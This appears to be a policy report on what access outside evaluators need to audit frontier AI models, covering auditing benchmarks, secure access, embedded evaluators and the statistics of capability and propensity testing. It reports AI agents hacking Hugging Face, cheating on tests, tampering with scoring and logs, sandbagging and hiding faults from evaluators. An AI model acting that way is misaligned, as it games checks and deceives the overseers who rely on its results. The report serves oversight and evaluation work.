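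The largest comparison so far is less favourable to white-box access. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour both by training on example conversations and by training on documents describing the behaviour, and used either a weaker or a stronger method to train each model not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

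With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It had the model continue raw text, outside the chat format, from a wide range of openings written by a helper model. White-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker concealment training. On models with the stronger concealment training, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than with chat alone.

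Results for individual models are mixed too. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when users discussed specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders, 14 with a tool that describes activations in plain language, and 15 with each of two black-box tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped the agent discover this, but having the model write the user's message exposed it in almost every run.

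AuditBench weakens, but doesn't refute, the claim that deeper access reveals more as a general rule. The researchers had checked that every model displayed its planted behaviour when given suitable prompts, so sampling could in principle find all of these faults, whereas white-box access should matter most for faults that sampling can't find. The agent also had no training data to search, and it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so it was hardly equivalent to a team of experts. On the other hand, Sheshadri and colleagues point out that models fine-tuned for one narrow behaviour may be easier to audit than models whose faults emerged more diffusely. If so, the white-box tools disappointed even on fairly easy targets.

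Black-box access also varies widely. An ordinary chat window doesn't let users remove the chat format or write the start of the model's answer, and the best tools in AuditBench needed one or the other. A developer could offer evaluators both options without exposing any weights, so this is probably the easiest improvement to make.

### Tools and time

Deeper access can reveal a fault only if evaluators can use it, and the AuditBench agent often couldn't. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion without a helper model, the agent never tried it. Deeper access can also add false positives as well as remove false negatives. When the researchers adjusted a model's activations to make it more honest, the model often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. That tool cut the success rate to 22.3%. In another case, the sparse autoencoder found features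 related to competitive programming, a strong clue that the model was faking solutions to coding problems, but the agent missed the connection.

Human experts would presumably do better, as they did in the hidden-objectives experiment, but they would still need working tools. Sheshadri and colleagues used sparse autoencoders that Goodfire had already built for Llama 3.3, an open model, and still had to filter the output in several stages before the agent could use it. No outsider will have such a tool ready for a new closed model on the first day, so unless the developer supplies one, the evaluator will have to spend part of the testing period building it.

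Testing time should be assessed as part of access. The EU code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with the latter. SecureBio had four days with OpenAI's Astra. By the 20-day standard, some prominent evaluations didn't reach even AL1, regardless of what the evaluators could see. Charnock and colleagues knew of no developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days.

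By one account, evaluators with three weeks or less usually have to rely on existing tests and basic prompting, because they lack the time to design new methods or rerun tests that failed. More access can save some time, since log-probabilities reduce the number of samples needed. But extensive internal results are of little use if evaluators don't have time to read them.

Longer testing also occupies the developer's staff and may delay the launch. The developer may keep training the model in the meantime, so the evaluator's report may describe a version that nobody will use. Starting on earlier checkpoints and repeating the key tests on the final model would help, if the developer agreed to both. The claim that evaluators have the time to use deeper access looks like the weakest part of the argument, although developers could fix the shortage of time fairly quickly if they wanted to.

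### Theft of weights and secure access

Developers object to giving evaluators more access mainly on security grounds. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without paying for it and can train away its safeguards. Even partial access may leak information, since researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a closed model's internal structure.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, mapped the security risks of such access for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Google supported the project, which drew on 39 experts, some from AI developers. Hurel and colleagues rated read access to a model's internals as a high risk for theft. They rated the ability to modify those internals as the riskiest access overall, because an intruder could plant a backdoor or remove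 safety controls. Querying alone was among the safest kinds of access, but still carried some risk because a rival can train a copy of the model on a large number of outputs. They describe their ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical.

The closest precedent for a leak through evaluator access is Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta distributed the model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. But Meta had given the researchers copies of the weights, which most proposals for secure access are designed to avoid.

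Casper and colleagues proposed an interface through which evaluators could run white-box procedures on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights. In one variant, evaluators develop their tests with full access to a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. Evaluators could also work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Hurel and colleagues add computing environments that block any export of data, logs of every session, and credentials that expire automatically. Contracts can penalise leaks, as they do in financial auditing.

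The methods for giving evaluators deeper access securely are not quite ready. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a clever evaluator might reconstruct weights from seemingly harmless outputs, so someone would have to settle disputes over particular requests. Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluation but consider it unfeasible for now. Charnock and colleagues think privacy tools must become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

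Researchers also disagree about how risky it is to let evaluators fine-tune the model. Charnock and colleagues include fine-tuning in AL2, which they think is unlikely to pose significant security risks, while Hurel and colleagues count it as modifying the model, their riskiest category. Most of the disagreement goes away if the evaluator fine-tunes an isolated copy that the developer deletes afterwards, because tampering with that copy wouldn't affect any customer. But the evaluator would still learn how to strip the safeguards, and that knowledge could leak.

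The security risk of giving evaluators access is fairly judged against the risks that developers already accept. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be more likely than auditors to carry secrets to competitors, since competitors keep trying to hire them. Evaluators who work for several developers might also carry secrets between them. The risk seems tolerable for most of AL1 and AL2, and probably for white-box work done on the developer's own machines, but handing over the weights is much harder to defend.

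### The US block on early access for UK AISI

A government can also intervene in the access a developer gives an evaluator, as the US government did in September 2026. On 1 September, Anthropic launched its Mythos 5.1 model without giving UK AISI the usual early access, which similar US bodies had received. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a House of Commons committee that no organisation outside the US had the model. Anthropic and OpenAI launched further models on 22 September. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Politico's sources said that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

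UK AISI had long-standing arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Neither the institute's competence nor the security of any particular testing method was the issue. Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 without explanation, and it is less clear who made that decision. British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

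The block did not last long. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The institute's access still depends on voluntary agreements with the developers. When Bloomberg pressed Narayan on how durable the arrangement with the US was, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

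## Access to the developer's records, staff and training runs

An evaluator with unlimited access to a model would still have trouble answering some questions about it, such as how the developer trained it. Suppose the graders in a reinforcement learning run marked the model down whenever its written reasoning mentioned cheating. The model might have stopped cheating or only stopped mentioning it, and its reasoning would not show which. The training records would at least show that the developer had applied this pressure. They can also show behaviour that the finished model may never repeat. OpenAI found that during training GPT-5.6 Sol had left instructions for later versions of itself to hide errors and unwanted behaviour from users, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*.

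Evaluators also need the company's logs to find out what a model has already done inside the company. Apollo Research worries that a misaligned model might set up unauthorised copies of itself on the developer's computers or interfere with the training of its successor. An evaluator can stage a similar situation and see how the model behaves, but that won't reveal whether the model has already done either of these things. The Decoder reported that in July 2026 METR called on developers to record such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally through independent researchers. METR wanted investigators to work out what "motives" lay behind the misbehaviour and how training had produced them.

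To check whether a company keeps its own safety commitments, an evaluator needs to know who did what and when. For example, if a developer has promised to test every model before its staff start using it, the evaluator needs to know when the tests finished, when staff began using the model and who approved it. Messages between employees may matter too, especially if someone objected.

### The Hugging Face investigation

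Three outsiders, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, got a close look at records of this kind after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Mother Jones, OpenAI initially gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice.

The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, each in its own sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to isolate it from other systems. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, reported that the agents developed a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring software into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents used a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. An evaluator could hardly have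 reconstructed any of this by prompting the model afterwards, because it depended on what hundreds of agents had told one another.

OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited it to the week of 7–13 July, as The Indian Express reported in *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. By then, the agents had been breaking into systems for about two months without anyone noticing. OpenAI's own 38-page report touched on the whole two months, but in less depth than METR's 91-page report, so the public has mainly the company's account of most of that period. This is a serious gap because an investigator would look at the earlier weeks to learn why OpenAI's monitoring missed the agents for so long.

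The investigators were also short of time. If all three had read only on site, in eight-hour days, they would have had about seven minutes for each of the 1,200 agents. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the team considered a manual analysis "completely infeasible" in the time available. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents instead. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. They did not notice it lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

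Honest mistakes were a more immediate problem. Greenblatt complained that the AI's output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI was "very credulous" and was often swayed by the rogue agents' own reasoning. The investigation was still substantive because it exposed behaviour that outsiders could not have found without the records.

### METR's access at Anthropic

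The Hugging Face team visited OpenAI to study one incident. Anthropic offered METR a longer-term arrangement in October 2026. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It would instead let evaluators see the information and report their conclusions, aiming to close the gap between what outsiders and the company understand about its systems.

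Six METR employees received Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This encouragement may matter as much as the computers, because an employee can point an evaluator to a document the evaluator would not have known to search for.

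METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier scheme that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the bottom tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to limited redactions. METR has similar publication rights.

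News reports differ on how much Anthropic keeps from METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain "off limits". An earlier version of the story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, said METR may not publish information in these categories, which would allow its staff to see it.

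Access to architectural details and legally privileged material could be important to an evaluation. A model's architecture partly determines whether its reasoning appears in text that monitors can read or stays inside its activations. Legal privilege protects confidential communications with lawyers, and companies that suffer data breaches often have their lawyers direct the investigation so that they can claim privilege over the findings. An AI developer could do the same after an incident with its agents. If METR cannot see privileged material, it might miss the most candid account of a serious incident.

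The new access did not immediately extend to everything METR wrote about Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on the risk report. METR published this review five days after Anthropic's announcement, but the work had started under older terms. A reader who had seen the news and skipped the note on access could easily have assumed that embedded evaluators had written the review.

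### OpenAI's four engagements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026. It gave each of four assessors a specific question and access suited to that question. The announcement, which thezvi quoted at length, describes the following initial work.

| Assessor | Question | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against OpenAI, and would its safeguards detect it? | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to |
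| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests and monitors miss? | Checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records from that run | One run; a second study, of monitoring, awaits agreement on scope |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's alignment tests, and what do they leave out? | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documentation, some researchers | Six weeks; a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027 |
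| Goodfire | What do the model's internals reveal during training? | Internal models and systems | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

These engagements involve much more than prompting a finished model. METR can read rollouts from the training run as well as the alarms OpenAI's monitors raised, so it can look for misbehaviour the monitors missed. Within the chosen run, METR sets its own priorities and can revise its searches and experiments as it learns more.

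Apollo's question is broader and may be harder to answer. One of the four claims it will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. OpenAI's list for the first stage includes behaviour that its monitors flagged, but an evaluator can't estimate how much the monitors missed from that alone, so Apollo would also need a sample of unflagged activity. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

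None of the four assessors is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi considers an embedded evaluator's main job. OpenAI presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House accord. The programme may well support them, but Altman's September pledge of employee-like access went further than the accord.

### METR's proposal for an alignment assessment

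METR had set out three proposals in October, in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. The first, on control, would examine whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm without getting caught. The second would examine how much AI is speeding up the developer's research. In the third, the alignment assessment, METR would analyse internal incidents at the developer and ask whether its training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment.

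The two parts of the alignment assessment belong together, because a fall in incidents after a change in training may only mean that the model has become better at hiding them. Besides comparing checkpoints, an evaluator could repeat part of the training without the suspected pressure and see whether the bad behaviour returns. METR therefore wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. It also proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

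METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, citing Hugging Face as an example, but OpenAI gave it access to one training run. In a footnote to its November announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was "less expansive than what METR outlines in their alignment assessment proposal", which it said envisaged a broad survey of misalignment.

The run is a sensible choice because it is OpenAI's largest so far, and its checkpoints and rollouts should help METR judge whether training hid some bad behaviour. But METR will learn little about incidents in other runs or in everyday internal use. OpenAI's list of materials for METR also omits the training code, although the company said it gives assessors source code where their evaluation needs it. Without the code, METR could see what happened during the run but would struggle to test why. A good result would support a claim about this run,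 but it would be much weaker evidence that OpenAI's models are aligned.

### The arguments over scoped access

Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access to what a particular question requires. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property is often also relevant to the risks. For example, a training method may cause a fault and also be the company's main advantage over its rivals. The worry that evaluators will carry secrets between developers applies to METR, which now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Accounting firms can assign separate teams to competing clients, but METR has few staff to divide.

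The companies also argue that an evaluator doesn't need access to everything. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) recommends engaging assessors at the times and depths likely to produce meaningful results, given the risk and the assessors' qualifications. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI made a similar case for the company's November programme, writing that assessors would get the sensitive tools and models that matter most for "key, relevant and timely safety claims". This seems right for some questions. Transluce can judge the quality of a set of alignment tests without reading employees' messages, and developers have to secure every additional system they open to outsiders.

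A developer can choose the relevant records only if it already knows roughly where the faults are. OpenAI did not know for two months what its agents were doing. An evaluator whose access is based on the company's view of its risks will tend to miss the same faults the company misses.

Critics object in particular to limits on whom the assessors can talk to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to speak to employees, and that none had access to OpenAI's Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. It also said that embedded evaluations have no common standards yet and that it expected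 to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

Suppose five of a company's 1,000 employees know about a serious problem. An evaluator who interviews 30 people chosen at random has only about a 14% chance of meeting any of the five, so being free to choose interviewees would not help much by itself. The evaluator's best hope is that one of the five comes forward. The rule on unapproved contacts discourages this, because an employee with something awkward to report would expect the company to hear about the conversation before it took place.

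Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made the same complaint more bluntly. By thezvi's account, they argued that the arrangement made it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public. All three have a grievance against the company, but they had also been closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI had ostensibly fired them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the firings were justified, they might make other employees hesitate to talk to an evaluator.

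Anthropic's more generous terms still leave METR with only six people to do the work. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Krell pointed out that those banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of procedure behind them. He expected METR's six to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents. Bank examiners also have a legal right to a bank's records, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

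### Whether employee-level access is necessary or sufficient

Evaluators with much less access than employees have found real faults in a developer's risk reporting. In May 2026, METR concluded from Anthropic's February risk report and related exchanges that the report's section on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the framing of its questions, among other problems. METR also thought the argument overlooked ways AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

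METR documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies for its *Frontier Risk Report*, according to The Decoder. It worked from what Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had agreed in advance to provide, including their internal models' raw chain of thought.

A careful reader can spot bad reasoning in a document, but can't tell from the document alone whether the facts behind it are accurate and complete. Even if Anthropic's survey had been large and well designed, a reviewer working from documents would have had to trust that the company had reported it accurately and left out no contrary evidence. The access an evaluator needs therefore depends on the claim being checked. Documents may be enough to check an argument, but checking a specific fact, such as the date of a test, requires the relevant record. To confirm that nothing important is missing, an evaluator has to be able to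 search where the developer did not suggest looking, and employee-level access is the most practical way proposed so far to allow that.

A legal right to demand documents and question staff could work as well as employee-level access, perhaps better. Companies restrict sensitive projects to the people working on them, so ordinary employees can't necessarily see everything. How much an evaluator with "employee-level" access can see therefore depends on which employee the developer has in mind.

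Employee-level access is not enough. The Hugging Face investigators had far more material than they could read, and the AI tools they used to read it were unreliable. Apollo's team of six will work for four months, which gives it about 500 working days, compared with the 18 that the Hugging Face team spent on site. But OpenAI's agents can still produce records faster than six people can read them. Evaluators will probably have to keep using AI for most of the reading, so they need ways to check it. They could plant known misbehaviour in the records and count how much of it the AI finds. They could also have people read a random sample of what the AI dismissed.

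### Scope limitations in financial audits

Financial auditors also work with records that belong to the company they are examining, and they have firm rules about what to do when they can't see those records. Under the International Standards on Auditing, which many countries use, an auditor may accept an engagement only if the company's managers agree to provide all the information they know to be relevant, anything else the auditor asks for, and unrestricted access to the people the auditor considers it necessary to question. A list of pre-approved interviewees would not meet the last condition. If managers propose a restriction so severe that the auditor expects to be unable to give an opinion, the auditor must normally turn the work down.

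Sometimes managers impose a restriction later. The auditor first asks them to remove it, then takes the matter to the board and looks for other evidence. If that fails, the outcome depends on how much the missing evidence could matter. Suppose a company won't let its auditor count the stock in one warehouse, which makes up 8% of its assets. The auditor would probably issue a qualified opinion, which vouches for the accounts except for the possible effects of that stock. If the company withheld most of its bank records, errors could affect all the accounts, and the auditor would have to withdraw or issue a disclaimer, which states that the auditor can give no opinion.

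AI evaluators have begun to do something similar. Apollo plans to state in its reports which questions it could not assess, and METR's reviewers described their access at the top of their October review. But an AI company loses little when an evaluator reports a gap, because nobody refuses a model on the grounds that its evaluator couldn't see the training code. In contrast, the US Securities and Exchange Commission generally won't accept a listed company's annual accounts if the auditor has qualified the opinion because of missing evidence, so a company that withholds records from its auditor risks its stock market listing.

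### The dispute over Chinese audit files

American regulators faced a similar refusal when they tried to inspect the auditors themselves. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities did not let the board fully inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing sovereignty and state secrets. Meanwhile, about 200 Chinese companies sold shares to American investors with audits that the board could not check.

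Negotiation had achieved little by 2020, when Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The act barred a company's shares from trading in the United States if the board could not inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. In August 2022 the Chinese authorities signed an agreement that let the board choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete audit files and interview the staff involved. Its inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, and in December the board announced that it had obtained full access for the first time. Later that month, Congress shortened the limit from three years to two.

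The board examined eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and found serious deficiencies in seven of them. Some of the most sensitive files may have stayed out of the inspectors' reach despite the threat, because five large state-owned companies announced two weeks before the agreement that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange.

The trading ban was effective partly because denying access was enough to start the deadline running, without proof that the hidden audits were bad. It also threatened trading that the companies, and probably the Chinese government, wanted to keep. Although China had described the files as state secrets, the two sides found a way to inspect them once refusal carried the threat of a ban. This suggests that at least some of the confidentiality problems AI developers raise could also have practical solutions.

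AI currently has no equivalent. The White House accord is voluntary. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may eventually force the company to hand over internal documents, but a court case is slow and covers only what is in dispute. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, told The Indian Express that developers should have to report incidents and containment failures. Such reporting is still voluntary. He has asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill that would create a framework for independent oversight.

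The closest equivalent to the trading ban would be a rule that bars a developer from selling a model, or from selling it to the government, while its evaluator reports a serious scope limitation. Such a rule would give developers a strong reason to open their records on models they want to sell. It would have less effect on models they use only internally. The agents that hacked Hugging Face, for example, were still in testing at OpenAI. To cover such models, the penalty would have to withhold something the developer needs before it has a product to sell, such as permission to begin or continue a large training run.

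## Testing outputs, capabilities and propensities

An evaluator with good access still has to decide what a test result supports. Suppose an evaluator gives an AI agent 300 programming tasks, and the agent could finish each one faster by breaking into a server that it has no permission to use. The agent never does. The evaluator could then make any of these claims:

- an output claim, that the agent did not break into a server in these 300 runs
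- a capability claim, that the agent cannot break into a server like this one
- a propensity claim, that the agent will not break into servers once people are using it

Only the output claim follows directly from the evidence. The agent may know how to break in but have found the honest route easy enough, so its good behaviour doesn't show that it lacks the ability. Or it may be willing to break in but have overlooked the weak server, in which case a more observant agent with the same inclinations would behave worse. It may also have suspected that the server was bait.

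The most reassuring claim, if true, is that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because a model that can't break into a server won't do it for a malicious user or on its own initiative. But developers can make fewer such claims as their models improve. Anthropic could simply rule out dangerous autonomy in AI research for models below certain scores, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 says the model had roughly reached them. The company instead relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a staff survey, which covered 16 people according to the LessWrong post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability as "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's alignment as the main protection against misaligned behaviour. For the most dangerous abilities, then, safety increasingly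 depends on what a model will do, which is harder to test than what it can do.

### Elicitation and the lower bound

One genuine success shows that a model can do a task, but a model that fails might still succeed with better prompts, better tools or more computing power. Evaluators therefore treat a capability score as a lower bound.

UK AISI's hardest hacking test so far shows how much the computing budget matters. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would crack it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so it would have scored zero under a five-hour limit. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the older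 GPT-6 Astra also solved the test in every run it completed, but its median run took 42.6 hours. With a limit of a day and a half, most of its runs would have been recorded as failures.

UK AISI said that even these results showed only the models' minimum capabilities, since the models might do better with a bigger budget, human guidance or better scaffolding, which is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. But some conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The network had no security team to respond, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended. The score is therefore a lower bound on what the models can do in this network, but not against a well-defended company.

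Different versions of a model can also have different strengths. When Anthropic tested snapshots of Opus 4.6 from various points in training, some did better on tests related to weapons and others on hacking or autonomy. Anthropic counted the highest score from any snapshot, including those without safety training. This is a sensible precaution, since an evaluator with a single snapshot might get one that is weak in the area being tested.

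### From a low score to a low capability

Developers often want to argue in the other direction, from a low score to a low capability. To conclude from a failed hacking test that a model can't hack real companies, they need something like these premises:

1. The test is no harder than the real attacks that matter.
2. The evaluator gave the model tools, prompts and a computing budget as good as an attacker's.
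3. The evaluator made enough attempts to notice an ability that works only occasionally.
4. The model tried to succeed.
5. Nobody will later get much more out of the same model.

A test can be harder than real attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed the Zero Energy test on every attempt, but it was one of the models that hacked Hugging Face, a real company. Failing a hard test doesn't show that a model is harmless to people with weaker defences.

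Computing budgets are also often too small. UK AISI found that raising the usual limits changed both the measured capability of agents and how fast the best models appeared to be improving. Evaluators can't anticipate every tool that people will build after release, but they can leave a margin for those tools, for example by treating the model as somewhat better than it scored.

Too few attempts can also hide a real ability. If a model succeeds at an attack 5% of the time, an evaluator who makes ten attempts has a 60% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who keeps trying would need 20 attempts on average to succeed, which would cost about $3,400 if each attempt cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy. If attackers can afford that many attempts, a test with ten is underpowered, meaning it is too small to reliably detect the ability.

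The premise that the model tried is the hardest to check. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to sandbag, it seemed able to evade monitors built to detect sandbagging. That result doesn't show that the model would sandbag without being asked. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another model grade transcripts for signs of sandbagging, had a researcher read the suspicious ones, and checked for large drops in scores during training. It found no explicit sandbagging, but admitted in a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* that subtle sandbagging the model never put into words "could easily go undetected".

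Sandbagging should arguably be rare, because training mostly rewards models for succeeding. Underpowered testing is probably a much more common reason for misleadingly low scores today. But more time and money can fix an underpowered test, while repeating a test won't expose a model that underperforms every time.

### The three time horizons of GPT-5.6 Sol

A score is a lower bound only if the successes are genuine. METR (2026) had trouble establishing this in June, when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden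 source code that detailed the expected answer.

METR's estimate depended mostly on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating runs | What this assumes about those runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | The model couldn't have succeeded honestly | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | The remaining runs are representative | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
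| Count as successes | The model could have succeeded honestly | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model and the tasks are the same. METR wanted to know whether the model could do each task honestly, but a run in which the model cheats doesn't show this. The measured capability therefore depends on the model's propensity to cheat. Leaving out the cheating runs doesn't solve the problem, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

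METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. This conclusion may well be right, but METR inferred it, partly from OpenAI's own results, instead of measuring it.

UK AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat, and that the models often didn't mention it in their reasoning or admit it when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that cheating rates in the institute's hacking tests ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with no clear link between cheating and capability.

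Evaluators can sometimes find out whether a model needed a shortcut by removing it and running the task again. Anthropic did this after finding that Opus 4.6 had reached 11 answers on a web-search benchmark by unintended means. With the leaked answers blocked, the model still got eight of the 11 right. Rerunning tasks takes time, and a model that looks for shortcuts may find another.

Propensity claims can depend on capability claims in turn. According to METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that its assessment had found no evidence of dangerous misaligned goals, and that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from an assessment of that kind. But a test of whether a model can hide its goals is a capability test, so it works only if the model tries its best, and a model that is hiding goals has a reason to underperform.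 Evaluators can partly avoid this circularity by testing weaker models and earlier checkpoints, which are less likely to manage such a deception, and tracking how the ability grows.

### How much 300 clean runs can show

The agent that never broke into a server in 300 runs might still do so occasionally. If it breaks in with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is about 1%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, *n* clean runs give a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three.

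If customers give the agent a million tasks a day, a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 break-ins a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the 300 runs don't rule out 10,000. To bring the upper bound down to one break-in a day, the evaluator would need about three million clean runs.

Larger tests help, but not enough to rule out rare failures. When Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, it ran a simulated research task 20,000 times with prompts that explained how inaccurate data would cause harm. The model never falsified the data, but by the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the falsification rate is 0.015%, which still allows up to 150 falsifications in a million similar tasks.

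The assumption that runs are independent is also optimistic. If the 300 runs consist of ten scenarios repeated 30 times each, they are good evidence about those ten scenarios but much weaker evidence about any other. The test then samples only ten scenarios, and ten clean results give an upper bound of about 26% on the failure rate across scenarios. Failures in use may also cluster. The agents that hacked Hugging Face exchanged information on a message board, so one agent's discovery could change what many others did.

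Even three million clean runs would support a propensity claim only if the agent behaves in tests as it does in use.

### Evaluation awareness

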